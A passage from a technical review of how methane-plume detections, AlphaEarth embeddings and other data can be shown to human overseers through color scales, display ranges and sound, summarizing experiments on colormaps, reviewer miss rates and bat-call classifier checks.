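| Outlined by the first reviewer | Released in the catalog | 366 |
| | Waiting for review | 8 |
| | Rejected by later reviewers | 25 |
| Not outlined | Judged real | 157 |
| | Undecided | 53 |
| | Rejected | 37 |

The team concluded that the reviewers may have missed at least 25% of large plumes. The share depends on which detections are counted. The 157 missed plumes are 24% of all 646 detections, but that total includes many that nobody accepted as plumes. They are 28% of the 556 detections that the first reviewer outlined or the team judged real, and 30% if the 33 outlined detections that were rejected or still pending are left out.

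None of these is the reviewers' true miss rate, because they all leave out plumes that the software also missed. The team also judged the 157 plumes itself, knowing that its software had flagged every one. A stronger test would have mixed these detections with ordinary false alarms and given them all to reviewers who didn't know which were which.

Batchu, Conserva and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning on hyperspectral radiance*, using a model they trained to read EMIT's full spectra instead of a filter image. In 1,084 scenes, the model found 84% of the 1,689 plumes listed in the catalog, but a third of its 2,210 detections weren't listed. They give three likely reasons: the model may find plumes too weak to stand out in a filter image, the reviewers may have omitted real plumes, and some detections are probably false.

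Evidence from outside the catalog suggests that the model finds real gas. It detected five of seven deliberate methane releases and found possible plumes at 24 of the world's 25 highest-emitting landfills, while the catalog had plumes at 17. But it also made 1,513 detections in 20,000 scenes where NASA expected few plumes, and only 355 of them passed a spectral check. An overseer who sees only a filter image would have trouble judging this model, because it may rely on evidence that the image doesn't contain.

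### Why the reviewers may have missed them

Růžička and colleagues attribute the missed plumes to confirmation bias (favoring evidence that fits what one already believes) and ambiguous visual cues. They suspect that analysts short on time focus on places where they have found leaks before, and that they accept a doubtful plume more readily when they see equipment on the ground that could be its source. This is plausible, but they didn't test it experimentally, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured how large these biases are.

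The locations of the missed plumes somewhat support the idea that the cues were ambiguous. Many were in and around Southeast Asia, where clouds and noise make plumes hard to see. Others were in Australia, where quarries and mines often cause false readings and reviewers may have learned to distrust readings near them. The Australian cases fit poorly with the idea that industrial sites make people too ready to see plumes, because a visible mine may have made a real plume less believable.

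The team also blames the caution built into the review process. That can explain the 25 plumes that later reviewers rejected, but the first reviewer never outlined the 157, so a rule requiring three people to agree couldn't have removed them. Analysts may also have missed plumes through haste. They take about 37 seconds on average to search a scene, and could overlook a plume in that time without being biased about where it was.

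Visible infrastructure also affects which plumes reviewers reject. They are likely to reject a high reading in wilderness with no visible equipment nearby, even though a buried pipeline could be leaking or the site could be newer than their map. This skepticism is reasonable because leaks are more common near wells and landfills. But if reviewers keep rejecting these readings, the catalog will contain few leaks in wilderness, and reviewers who learn from it will become even more skeptical.

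If the team relied on visible equipment to decide which of the 247 new detections were real, the count of 157 may leave out some of the leaks that the old process was worst at finding. An experiment could measure this effect by showing reviewers the same filter images of plumes known from other evidence to be real, with and without the map of facilities.

### Checking the shape of the spectrum

The method that the software used to test its detections, called a spectral fit, relies on evidence that a filter image throws away. Suppose one unit of methane removes 1, 2 and 1 units of light from three bands, and suppose for simplicity that the bands vary equally and independently in the background. Pixel P has lost 2, 4 and 2 units of light, and pixel Q has lost 0, 6 and 0. The matched filter gives both a value of 2:

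P: (2×1 + 4×2 + 2×1) / (1² + 2² + 1²) = 12/6 = 2

Q: (0×1 + 6×2 + 0×1) / (1² + 2² + 1²) = 12/6 = 2

P and Q would look identical in the filter image. But two units of methane should remove 2, 4 and 2 from the three bands. That matches P exactly and is off by 2 in every band for Q.

The real method starts with an outline of the suspected gas, drawn by a neural network or a person. The software picks 40 points inside it and pairs each with a point outside that has a similar spectrum in bands where methane absorbs little. Dividing the inside spectra by the outside ones cancels most of the ground's color and leaves a curve showing how much light got through the gas. The software then fits methane's absorption to this curve, along with a smooth adjustment for any remaining difference in the ground. The score is the average absolute error of the fit, so a low score means a good match.

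The fit doesn't replace the neural networks, because it needs an outline to start from. But it ranked the candidates much better than the networks' own confidence did. An analyst who inspected the top 1,000 candidates would find 71% more plumes by following the fit's ranking. The curve also serves as a rendering that a reviewer can check to see whether a streak over empty desert has the spectrum of methane.

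In January 2026 the team began running the software on each day's new EMIT scenes and sending analysts every detection with a fit score under 0.3. By the end of March it had processed 7,976 scenes and raised 46 alerts. Analysts judged 43 of them correct and one incorrect. They counted the other two separately, one as a possible plume tail and the other as uncertain. Searching all those scenes by hand would have taken about 81 hours.

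This is an excellent record on false alarms, but it doesn't show how many leaks the software missed, and the team accepts that the strict threshold excludes smaller ones. The software did less well on the archive, where reviewers rejected 62 of the 646 detections made with the same threshold and left 53 undecided. Some of the rejected detections may well have been real leaks, since reviewers often rejected them for lack of evidence without having shown that there was no leak.

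One alert shows how hard it can be to confirm a leak afterward. EMIT recorded a very large plume on February 21, and the software flagged it on February 24. The satellite Tanager-1 imaged the site on February 27 and detected no plume. The team takes this as confirmation that the leak had stopped. The second image is consistent with that, but it doesn't verify the original detection, because gas from six days earlier would have blown away.

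The software worked less well for other gases, whose absorption is weaker or less distinctive. In about 7,200 scenes, the team found 78 ammonia plumes, 219 nitrogen dioxide plumes and 51 carbon monoxide plumes. For ammonia, the networks' confidence in a plume's shape distinguished real plumes from false ones better than the spectral fit did. Neither measure did this well for nitrogen dioxide, and many of the false plumes lay over water, possibly because of algae. The fit was more helpful for carbon monoxide, but limestone mines could still produce false readings.

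Changing the bands sometimes resolved a doubtful case. In 13 scenes, an ammonia plume overlapped a known methane plume. The two gases absorb at some of the same wavelengths, so the ammonia could have been a misreading of the methane. When the team recalculated the ammonia images without the shared wavelengths, eight of the plumes were still clearly visible, and the team discarded the other five.

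### Showing AlphaEarth's numbers as colors

The designers of a methane image know what they are looking for and its spectrum, but people displaying AlphaEarth's 64 unlabeled numbers have neither advantage. A common way to display them is to assign three of the numbers to red, green and blue. There are 64 × 63 × 62 = 249,984 ways to do this if color order counts, and nothing in the embedding indicates which would suit a particular decision.

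Rahman (2026), in *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence*, compared the numbers with 26 environmental measurements to look for meanings, using 12.1 million samples from the continental United States. The number A57 had a rank correlation of +0.78 with annual rainfall (1 means that places rank in the same order on both quantities, and −1 means that they rank in the opposite order). A40 had the same correlation with daytime surface temperature, and A26 had a correlation of −0.74 with tree cover.

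A designer could show these three as red, green and blue. More red would then tend to mean more rain, more green would mean hotter ground and more blue would mean fewer trees. But labeling the red channel "rainfall" would be a mistake, because A57 is almost as strongly correlated with leaf area (+0.76) and the dew point (+0.74), and it tends to be lower at high elevations. An overseer who saw the red fade between two years couldn't tell from the color whether the area had become drier or had lost vegetation.

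The meanings also depend on the method used to find them. Rahman identified the main variable for each number by correlation, by its importance to a set of decision trees, and by its influence on a neural network. The first two methods agreed for only 11 of the 64 numbers, and all three agreed for none. The 11 included A57, A40 and A26, so their labels are among the better supported.

All 64 numbers together contain much more information than any one of them. Using all of them, the decision trees explained 97% of the variation in average air temperature and 94% in a standard measure of greenness, but only 56% in population density and 15% in the amount of land that drains through each point. An overseer checking a flood model has good reason to worry about the last figure, because no choice of three colors can show drainage patterns that the embedding barely records.

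*What on Earth is AlphaEarth?* reports more than 130,000 experiments in which a program had to distinguish one type of land cover from all the others, using only the most helpful of the 64 numbers. To reach 98% of its performance with the full set, the program needed two numbers for open water, four for mangroves, five for built-up land and twelve for shrubland. Of the ten types with published counts, only water needed three or fewer, so a three-color picture will probably leave out useful evidence about the rest. The paper found no role for 21 of the numbers, but that only means they weren't needed to identify land cover.

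Anyone who combines the two studies should check the labels first. Rahman's labels run from A00 to A63, and the land-cover study's run from A01 to A64. If both use the same order, Rahman's rainfall number A57 is A58 in the land-cover study, where it is one of the 21 with no known role. The land-cover study's A57 is a different number, which that study associates with moss and lichen. A designer who overlooked this could put the wrong legend on a picture that otherwise looked fine.

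A three-color view can hide very large differences. Each AlphaEarth embedding has a length of 1, which means that the squares of its 64 numbers add up to 1. If they contribute equally on average, the three displayed numbers account for 3/64 of that total, or about 5%, and the 61 hidden ones account for the rest. Two places with the same three displayed numbers have the same color, but their embeddings could be as far apart as

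2√(1 − 3/64) ≈ 1.95,

when the greatest possible distance between any two embeddings is 2. Real places with matching colors are unlikely to differ by that much, because the numbers are related to each other. *NeurEO* (2026), a small study of locations in the United Kingdom, found that their embeddings varied in effect along fewer than ten dimensions. That is still several more than a screen can show as color.

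A designer might try to get around this by mixing all 64 numbers into the three combinations that vary most, but the largest variations aren't always the ones that matter. *NeurEO* removed the patterns most closely related to land cover and elevation, which revealed geographic differences that those patterns had been hiding. An overseer looking for a change within forests might therefore learn more from a picture that leaves out the difference between forest and farmland, even though that is the most obvious difference in the data.

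If the overseer only needs to know whether a place has changed, one computed number may be better than three colors. For embeddings a and b of the same place in two different years, the sum

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₆₄b₆₄

equals 1 if they are identical and gets smaller as they move apart. This uses all 64 numbers, so no change in the embedding can escape it, though a small one may be too faint to see on a map. It doesn't show what kind of change occurred. Equal drops may not mean equally large changes on the ground either, because, as *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* points out, knowing what each number represents doesn't reveal how the numbers relate to one another. A designer would have to compare the scores with places where the size of the change is already known before telling an overseer how large a drop should cause concern.

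## Choosing colors and display range

A methane filter image gives each pixel one number, which a designer has to turn into a color. This requires a color scale, which assigns a color to each value, and a display range, which sets the lowest and highest values the scale covers. Software often sets both by default, even though they can determine whether an overseer sees a faint plume.

### How color scales differ

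Colors differ in lightness (how close they are to white or black), hue (whether they are red, green, blue and so on) and chroma (how vivid they are). A standard color model called CIELAB gives every color three coordinates. L* runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, a* from green to red, and b* from blue to yellow. The distance between two colors,

ΔE = √((ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²),

estimates how different they look. A color scale is perceptually uniform if equal steps in the data look like equal steps in color, so that a rise from 100 to 200 looks as large as a rise from 800 to 900.

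Most scales belong to one of three families:

- A **sequential** scale gets steadily lighter or darker. It can keep to one hue, such as blue, or pass through several. The popular viridis scale goes from dark purple through green to yellow.
- A **diverging** scale has a different hue at each end and a neutral color, usually white or gray, in the middle.
- A **rainbow** scale runs through the spectrum from blue to red. It is usually lightest near yellow and gets darker again toward red.

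A diverging color scale suggests that the middle value is special. Dasgupta, Poco and colleagues (2018) left diverging scales out of their experiment in *The Effect of Color Scales on Climate Scientists’ Objective and Subjective Performance* because the scientists they worked with felt that such a scale would wrongly imply that the data crossed zero.

Rainbow scales have no obvious order, so viewers need a legend to tell whether green means more than blue. People also tend to see these scales as bands of separate colors, so a smooth rise in the data can seem to have an edge where yellow changes to orange. Reda (2022), in *Rainbow Colormaps*, used survey data on color names to estimate how many distinct colors viewers would see in several scales. The estimates were six for jet (a common rainbow scale), four for viridis and two for a single-hue blue scale.

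Viewers can miss detail even when a color scale is perceptually uniform. Reda and Szafir (2020) point out in *Rainbows Revisited* that models such as CIELAB describe a few isolated patches of color, while real images contain many colors side by side. The eye also relies mainly on lightness to see fine detail. Dasgupta and colleagues cite experiments in which viewers couldn't see pictures of faces whose colors varied only in hue and saturation. A scale with equal ΔE steps could fail in the same way if its steps differed only in hue.

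### How the display range hides and reveals a plume

A typical screen has 256 levels for each color channel, numbered 0 to 255. To show a value v in gray, software usually calculates

level = 255 × (v − low) / (high − low),

where low and high are the ends of the display range. Values below the range become black and values above it become white, which is called clipping.

Suppose a filter image contains ordinary ground at 50 ppm·m, noisy ground at 150, and three plumes at 600, 2,000 and 10,000. The table gives the gray level of each under five display ranges.

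| Display range (ppm·m) | Ground (50) | Noisy ground (150) | Faint plume (600) | Strong plume (2,000) | Very strong plume (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10,000 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 51 | 255 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 13 | 38 | 153 | 255 | 255 |
| 0 to 150 | 85 | 255 | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 255 |
| 10 to 10,000, logarithmic | 59 | 100 | 151 | 196 | 255 |

With the full range, the faint plume is almost as black as the ground around it. Narrowing the range to 0–1,000 makes it obvious but turns the two stronger plumes the same white. With a range of 0–150, the noisy ground is also white, so an overseer could mistake it for gas. Starting the range at 1,000 makes the faint plume disappear. A different color scale can't bring it back, because the plume and the ground have the same value by the time the software picks a color.

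The logarithmic range shows equal ratios as equal steps and keeps all five places distinct. But it also makes the noise more prominent, and it can't show zero or negative values, which a matched filter produces wherever a pixel looks slightly less like methane than the background does.

The best display range depends on what the overseer has to decide. In the invented pipeline case, the overseer only had to decide whether each leak was worth a trip, so a range of 0–1,000 would suit that task. Ranking the leaks by size would require a wider range.

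Some software sets the display range automatically, from each image's lowest value to its highest, which can mislead people who compare images. If the lowest value in both images is zero, the 600 ppm·m plume gets a gray level of 15 when the highest value is 10,000 and 153 when it is 1,000. An overseer looking at the same site on two dates could conclude that a steady leak had grown enormously, when only a bright pixel elsewhere had changed. Using the same range for both dates prevents this.

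With a rainbow scale, the range also determines where the color bands fall. If yellow starts 60% of the way up the scale, it starts at 600 ppm·m on a range of 0–1,000 and at 900 ppm·m on a range of 0–1,500, so the plume seems to have a different edge in each picture. Dasgupta and colleagues note that many scientists deliberately adjust the range so that bright yellow or dark red falls on what they consider important. This can help if the band starts at a value that matters, such as the smallest leak worth a trip. If its position comes only from the default settings, the edge is a hallucinator, because an arbitrary choice produced it.

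### Experiments in which rainbows did badly

In *Evaluation of Artery Visualizations for Heart Disease Diagnosis* (2011), Borkin and colleagues asked people with medical training to find the parts of an artery wall where flowing blood exerts little drag, which is associated with disease. The team varied the colors and shape of the picture, and the table shows the share of low-drag areas that participants found.

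| | Rainbow scale | Diverging scale |
|---|---|---|
| 3D model of the arteries | 39% | 71% |
| Flat diagram of the arteries | 62% | 91% |

Going from the 3D rainbow picture to the flat diverging one changed both the colors and the shape, and it raised the share from 39% to 91%. Changing only the colors had a large effect, adding 32 percentage points in 3D and 29 in the flat diagram. Flattening alone added 23 points with the rainbow and 20 with the diverging scale. However, participants were always looking for low values, and Reda and Szafir report that the Borkin team thought diverging scales were especially good for that. The experiment doesn't show that a rainbow would do equally badly in a search for high values.

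In *Somewhere over the Rainbow*, Liu and Heer (2018) showed people patches of color from a scale and had them judge how far apart the colors were on it. Dasgupta and colleagues report that people were slowest and least accurate with the rainbow scale. This is good evidence that rainbow scales make it hard to compare the sizes of differences, though the test used only a few patches, without the shapes and patterns that people look for in a real image.

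Dasgupta and colleagues recruited 39 climate scientists, with a median of ten years' experience, and analyzed the answers of the 36 who didn't have a color vision deficiency. The scientists compared pairs of world maps of plant productivity simulated by climate models. The maps used a single-hue blue scale, the jet rainbow, or a scale named after Kindlmann that has vivid bands of color but gets steadily lighter.

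In one task, the scientists knew the global average of one map and had to estimate the average of the other. In another, they clicked where they thought the two maps differed most. Their error was the largest difference between the maps minus the difference at the place they clicked.

| Scale | Steady lightness | Color bands | Error in estimating the average | Error in finding the largest difference |
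|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Yes | No | 24% | 45% |
| Kindlmann | Yes | Yes | 32% | 39% |
| Rainbow | No | Yes | 37% | 41% |

Blue was clearly the best scale for estimating averages. Its advantage was largest when the two maps had similar patterns, where the error was 29% with blue and 49% with the rainbow. The Kindlmann scale did worse than blue despite having a wider range of lightness, which suggests that the color bands made averages harder to estimate.

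But the blue scale had the highest average error in finding the largest difference, although its gap with the rainbow scale was too small to be conclusive overall. In a third task, the scientists rated how similar the patterns in two maps were, and no scale was best overall. Their ratings matched the measured similarity best with the blue scale when the maps had similar averages, and with the rainbow scale when the averages differed.

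The scientists' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were more confident with the rainbow scale than with the blue one, and over 94% said they knew the rainbow scale best. Even when they rated their confidence in their estimates of the average above 3 out of 5, their error was 37% with the rainbow scale and 25% with the blue one. An overseer who asks for a familiar scale may therefore read the data less accurately.

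In *The misuse of colour in science communication*, Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020) object to rainbow-like color scales because their gradients are uneven and because people with color vision deficiency have difficulty reading them. Such deficiencies are common among men, so the second problem matters for any team of overseers.

### Experiments in which rainbows did well

Rainbow color scales are good for reading values. In *Graphical Perception of Continuous Quantitative Maps*, Reda, Nalawade and Ansah-Koi (2018) showed 90 people maps of artificial terrain and asked them to click on a point at an exact height, such as 750 feet. Of nine color scales, the rainbow gave the smallest errors on both smooth and finely detailed terrain. Its errors were roughly a fifth as large as those with a gray scale, while a single-hue blue scale was only slightly better than gray.

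A likely reason is that surroundings affect how light a color looks. A medium gray seems lighter next to black than next to white, so a viewer may match it to the wrong place on the legend, whereas yellow usually still looks yellow next to either. This advantage of the rainbow would matter much less on an interactive screen, where software can print the exact value under the cursor.

The same team tested whether 165 people could match a line across the map to a drawing of the hills and valleys along it. The choice of scale made no clear difference on smooth terrain. On detailed terrain, two diverging scales with even steps in lightness reliably improved performance over gray, but the other scales, including the rainbow, did not.

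Reda and Szafir showed each of 180 participants sets of four random-looking patterns, three generated by one statistical model and one by a slightly different model, and asked them to pick the odd one out. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Type of scale | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rainbow | 69.1% |
| Sequential with several hues | 67.4% |
| Diverging | 66.2% |
| Sequential with one hue | 63.3% |

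The differences are modest, but they come from 15,840 judgments. Color scales that included more colors with distinct names generally did better. Reda and Szafir suggest that viewers compare the number, size and arrangement of the colored patches, which is easier than comparing smooth gradients.

Reda and Szafir tested another 60 people on four scales to see whether the bands in rainbows also make people see differences that aren't there, as critics might argue. Half of the sets had no odd image, and participants could answer that there was no difference. They raised false alarms on about 20% of these sets, and scales with more named colors didn't produce noticeably more. Only a diverging scale stood out, with more false alarms than viridis.

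This weakens the case against rainbow color scales but doesn't settle it for an overseer with a single image. Someone comparing four images can see that a yellow edge appears in all of them and disregard it, but an overseer with only one may take the edge for a real boundary. Reda and Szafir acknowledge that rainbows could still mislead people in that situation.

Reda then ran a new experiment to look for a drawback. Each set of six images contained two odd ones. One differed in its global pattern, the overall arrangement of high and low areas, and the other in a small local feature, a faint oval that participants called a "bean." Reda had adjusted the two differences in earlier tests so that they were equally easy to find with viridis when shown separately. The 68 participants could choose only one image per set.

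| Scale | Share of correct choices that were the global difference |
|---|---|
| Jet rainbow | 87.2% |
| Blue-orange diverging | 77.8% |
| Viridis | 59.6% |
| Single-hue blue | 50.2% |

People using colorful scales found one of the two odd images more often overall, but usually the one with the global difference. To check that the number of colors was responsible, Reda repeated the experiment with three versions of another scale. All three had nearly the same steady increase in lightness but passed through different numbers of hues. The image with the global difference made up about half of the correct choices with the fewest hues and 78.7% with the most.

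These figures show what attracted people's attention, so someone who picked the global difference might still have found the bean if asked to look for it. But like these participants, an overseer who doesn't know what has gone wrong has no particular feature to look for, and a colorful scale could draw their attention away from a small fault.

### Why the results disagree

Ware, Stone and Szafir (2023) argue in *Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad* that avoiding rainbow colormaps has become dogma and that they are useful for some applications. The experiments support this, since the results depended on the task. Rainbows helped people match a color to a legend and compare overall patterns, but were worse for estimating averages, judging the distance between two colors and noticing small local changes.

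Diverging scales were the best for matching detailed terrain, but in Reda's later experiment a diverging scale drew people away from the beans, so differences in task don't explain everything. Reda suggests that the beans were harder because each one crossed several color bands and participants had to remember and compare many of them. This is plausible, but it means that "fine detail" is too broad a category for choosing a scale. A designer should test a scale on features similar in size and contrast to those overseers need to find.

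### Letting viewers switch scales

An overseer can use more than one color scale. In Reda's final experiment, 70 people looked for the one image in six that differed from the rest, either in its global pattern or in a bean. They could press a key at any time to switch between a single-hue blue scale and a blue-orange one.

Half of the participants hardly ever switched. The other half switched about 55 times on average over 32 sets, and they found the odd image 63.7% of the time, compared with 38.3% for those who rarely switched. Participants chose whether to switch, so some of this difference may be due to effort or skill. The switchers also took longer, at 23 seconds per set instead of 16. Both groups did well on easy attention-check questions, which makes it less likely that those who rarely switched were careless.

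The switchers were somewhat more likely to end on the scale that suited the difference they were looking for, but they spent only 51% of their time on it. The benefit may therefore come more from seeing both versions than from knowing which is better. An experiment that randomly assigned who got the switch would measure its effect properly. Meanwhile, offering the switch would add little work. At seven extra seconds per alert, the 1,445 alerts in the invented gas search would take less than three hours longer.

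### When darker means more

On most maps, viewers expect darker colors to represent larger amounts even before they read the legend, and a legend that reverses this doesn't remove the expectation. *Unifying Effects of Direct and Relational Associations for Visual Communication* (Schoenlein, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people read maps correctly but more slowly when the legend assigned lighter colors to larger amounts.

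The expectation that darker means more can reverse when people associate the mapped quantity with a light color. Schoenlein and colleagues showed 187 people maps without legends and asked which side had more sunshine or more shade. For shade, people almost always chose the darker side. For sunshine, they chose the lighter side more often the more strongly its color was associated with sunshine compared with the darker color. In a follow-up with 655 people, almost everyone read lighter as more once this difference was large enough.

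The background also affects how people read a map's colors. If the map seems to vary in opacity, people expect the more opaque areas to represent higher values. Those are the darker areas on a white background and the lighter areas on a black one. People may also read a light spot as a high value if it is at the center of very noticeable rings, like those on a weather map.

These rules don't predict every case. Zimnicki, Tseng and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of data distribution and granularity on color semantics*, tested ten scales on 1,723 people. They expected a large black area on a black background to look like a hole, leading people to read lighter colors as meaning more. This didn't happen with the scales that ended in black, but people did read lighter as more on smooth, mostly dark maps that used viridis or a similar scale, plasma, on a black background. The researchers couldn't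 explain why.

Gas images often show bright plumes on a dark background. If a designer switches the background from black to white but keeps the color scale, some overseers may read the plume as the place with the least gas. The safest approach is to show people the finished image without its legend and ask which colors they think mean more gas. Missing measurements need a color or pattern that isn't on the scale, so that nobody mistakes them for clean air.

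### The emotions that colors convey

Color scales can also make the same data seem cheerful or threatening. Braun, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Affective Color Scales for Colormap Data Visualizations*, asked students to rate how strongly they associated maps of forest biomass with words such as "calm," "disturbing" and "trustworthy." The maps used 16 color scales, which were red, yellow, green or blue, light or dark, and high or low in chroma. All had enough contrast in lightness to show detail.

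According to the summary of *Predicting affective connotation of visualizations from their constituent colors* (Schloss, Braun and colleagues, 2026), lighter, more vivid and bluer maps had more positive associations. The same color scale seemed more negative when more of the data values fell at its dark end, which in some cases changed a map from positive to negative overall.

Schloss and colleagues then tried to predict a picture's associations from those of its individual colors. If color i has association eᵢ and covers a share wᵢ of the picture, the prediction is

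E = Σ wᵢeᵢ.

For example, suppose a light color scores 0.8 for "positive" and a dark one scores 0.2. A map with equal areas of each would score 0.5, and a map that was 80% dark would score 0.32. Weighting the average by area worked better than a simple average when some colors covered much more of the picture than others. It also worked for bar charts and dot plots.

The display range probably also affects these associations, because it changes how much of the picture each color covers. If the scale gets darker as values rise, narrowing the range would darken the whole map and could make a harmless scene look more ominous.

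It is unclear whether this would change an overseer's decision. The ratings measured what people associated with the maps, not what they felt or would have done. Braun and colleagues also cite a study by Anderson and Robinson in which colors that suited a map's topic made the map seem more appropriate but didn't affect how well people matched the colors to their meanings. A designer can still easily avoid the risk by using the same scale and range for every alert, so that one doesn't look more alarming than another just because of its settings.

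### How Neptune became deep blue

The spacecraft Voyager 2 photographed Neptune in 1989. Its imaging team increased the contrast in many of the color pictures to bring out clouds, bands and a large dark storm, which also made the planet look deep blue. Captions explained this at the time, and planetary scientists knew about it. But people later reproduced the pictures without the explanation, and deep blue became the accepted color of Neptune. The familiar pictures of Uranus were closer to its natural color, so the two planets seemed more different in color than they are.

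In *Modelling the seasonal cycle of Uranus's colour and magnitude, and comparison with Neptune*, Irwin and colleagues (2024) recalculated both planets' colors using observations from the Hubble Space Telescope and the Very Large Telescope in Chile. The observations provided a full spectrum for each pixel, so the team could calculate how the eye's three kinds of cone would respond. Both planets were a similar pale greenish blue. Neptune was slightly bluer, which the team attributes to a thinner layer of haze.

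The enhancement was reasonable for studying clouds, but it became misleading when people used the pictures to judge the planet's color without the caption that would have warned them. An alert image could mislead in the same way if an overseer pastes it into a message to a manager. A plume displayed on a range of 0–150 ppm·m may look like an emergency to someone who can't see the range.

Designers can reduce this risk by putting the legend, the range and a note such as "contrast enhanced" inside the image, close enough to the data that people are unlikely to crop them out. Placing a small version with the standard range beside the enhanced one would help even more, because viewers could see how much the settings had changed.

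### Matching the display to the task

The scale recommendations below are based mostly on the experiments. The advice on ranges and legends is based mainly on how clipping works and on cases like Neptune, so designers should test it with their own overseers.

| Overseer's task | Color scale | Display range | Legend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the value at one point | Many distinct hues, or any clear scale with a number under the cursor | Wide enough that no important value is clipped | Numbered, with units |
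| Compare the averages of two images | One hue with steadily changing lightness | The same fixed range for both | One legend for both images |
| Find a small, faint feature | Few hues and strong lightness contrast, with a switch to a diverging scale | Narrow at first, then wider to check for noise and clipping | Marks showing where clipping starts |
| Compare the overall patterns of several images | Several distinct hues that color-deficient viewers can tell apart | The same fixed range for all | One legend for all images |
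| See what is above or below a reference value | Diverging, with the neutral color at the reference | Equal distances above and below the reference | The reference value labeled |
| Tell clean air from missing data | Any suitable scale, plus a separate pattern for missing data | Any range that leaves the pattern unchanged | A separate entry for missing data |
| Look for an unknown fault | A switch between single-hue and diverging scales | A standard range first, then an adjustable one | Updates with every change and stays in saved images |

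## Turning data into sound

An overseer has to look at a colored map to use it, but can listen to a sound while looking at something else. *Design and Evaluation of a New Auditory Display for the Pulse Oximeter* (Paterson, Sanderson and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which anesthesiologists looked at the patient monitor for only about 5–30% of an operation and depended on its sounds the rest of the time. Sound also suits data in which the timing of events matters, because people judge time more precisely by ear than by eye. Sound works poorly for maps and other data that an overseer needs to see all at once, because a listener hears each part only when it plays and must then remember it.

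### Two ways to make data audible

The most direct method, audification, treats each measurement as one sample of a sound wave. In *Recognition of Audified Data in Untrained Listeners*, Alexander, O'Modhrain and colleagues (2012) used it on 421,057 hourly measurements of the speed of the solar wind, the stream of particles flowing from the Sun. At the usual 44,100 samples a second, these 48 years of data play in less than ten seconds. A pattern that repeats every 27 days, roughly one rotation of the Sun as seen from Earth, would become a hum at 68 Hz. A yearly cycle would become a 5 Hz wobble, too slow to hear as a tone. The playback speed therefore affects which patterns a listener can notice, much as the display range does for a picture.

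Nineteen people listened to 24 clips and chose one of five sources for each: solar wind, a brain cell, an earthquake, artificial noise or an artificial tone. On average, they correctly identified 9.2 of the 18 clips of real data, compared with 3.6 expected from guessing. However, thirteen of them had heard such sounds before. The other six averaged 7.8, but that group was too small to rule out luck.

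The other main method, parameter mapping, uses data values to control a property of a synthetic sound, such as its pitch, loudness or tempo. Designers use pitch most often. *Perceiving Slope and Acceleration* (Fan, Smith and colleagues, 2025) advises against using loudness for continuous quantities because people hear only coarse differences in it and remember it badly, and because background noise and playback equipment affect it. Parameter mapping gives a designer more control than audification, but it leaves out any pattern that the chosen values don't contain.

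### Checking bat calls by ear

A heterodyne bat detector tuned to 48 kHz turns calls at 46 kHz and 50 kHz into the same 2 kHz tone, because each is 2 kHz away from that setting. A listener therefore can't tell the two calls apart by the pitch of the tone.

Slowing the recording tenfold, known as time expansion, lowers the two calls to 4.6 and 5.0 kHz, a difference of about 9% that most people can easily hear. But a thousand two-second recordings then take more than five and a half hours to play instead of 33 minutes.

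Some bat detectors divide a call's frequency by ten without slowing the call. This avoids the delay, but a call that lasts five thousandths of a second is still only a brief click, so its pitch is hard to judge. According to *Lost in Translation*, a 2025 review of acoustic bat research, this method also captures less detail about a call's loudness and its harmonics (the higher frequencies that accompany its main one).

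Suppose an AI classifier assigns a 50 kHz call to the common pipistrelle, whose calls are usually near 45 kHz. Someone listening through a heterodyne detector set to 48 kHz would hear the same tone as for a typical call at 46 kHz and might accept the name. Their agreement would be almost no evidence that the classifier was right. The listener needs the time-expanded sound or a spectrogram to notice that the call is in a range that could belong to either of two species. Even then, the species may remain uncertain. *An Efficient Neural Network Design Incorporating Autoencoders* notes that experts can't separate all bat species flawlessly by sound alone.

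*Automated echolocation classifiers vary in accuracy for northeastern U.S. bat species* (2024) concludes that commercial classifiers can be highly inaccurate even on high-quality recordings, and recommends that a qualified analyst verify their results. Surveyors often check only a sample. In *Solar fields in farmlands, their impact on bat presence and activity* (2026), surveyors checked 1% of the files for each species to estimate the classifier's error. This works for common bats, but a species with 100 files would get only one check. If the classifier were wrong about 20 of those files, that check would have an 80% chance of finding no error.

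### How small a difference people can hear

Suppose a designer maps data onto the octave from 440 to 880 Hz with the formula

f = 440 × 2ˣ,

where x is 0 at the bottom of the data range and 1 at the top. Musicians divide an octave into 1,200 cents, with 100 cents to a semitone (the step between neighboring piano keys). A change of 1% of the range therefore shifts the pitch by 12 cents, which is a 0.7% change in frequency.

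Healthy listeners can detect a change in frequency of about 0.5% between 500 and 4,000 Hz, according to *Are Anesthesiology Providers Good Guessers?* (Riveros Perez, Jimenez and colleagues, 2019). That is 8.6 cents, which gives about 139 distinguishable steps in an octave. If the data range is mapped onto one octave, a listener could just hear a change of 1% of the range but would miss a change of 0.5%.

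Mapping equal steps in the data to equal steps in frequency would make small changes harder to hear among high values. With f = 440 × (1 + x), raising x by 0.01 raises the pitch by 17 cents at the bottom of the range but only 9 cents at the top.

The data range matters as much for sound as for color. If the octave covers 0 to 10,000 ppm·m of methane, ordinary ground at 50 and a faint plume at 600 are 66 cents apart, less than a semitone. With a range of 0 to 1,000, they are 660 cents apart. Spreading the data over three octaves would triple either gap.

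These thresholds describe how well people compare two tones heard close together in good conditions. Judging what value a single tone represents is much harder, because very few people have absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison.

### Whether higher pitch should mean more

A mapping also needs a polarity, which is positive if a higher pitch means a larger value and negative if it means a smaller one. Walker and Mauney (2010) tested which polarity listeners expect in *Universal Design of Auditory Graphs*. They played tones from 90 to 3,200 Hz and asked people to give each tone a number for the temperature, size or other quantity it seemed to represent. If the numbers tended to fall as the pitch rose, the listener expected negative polarity.

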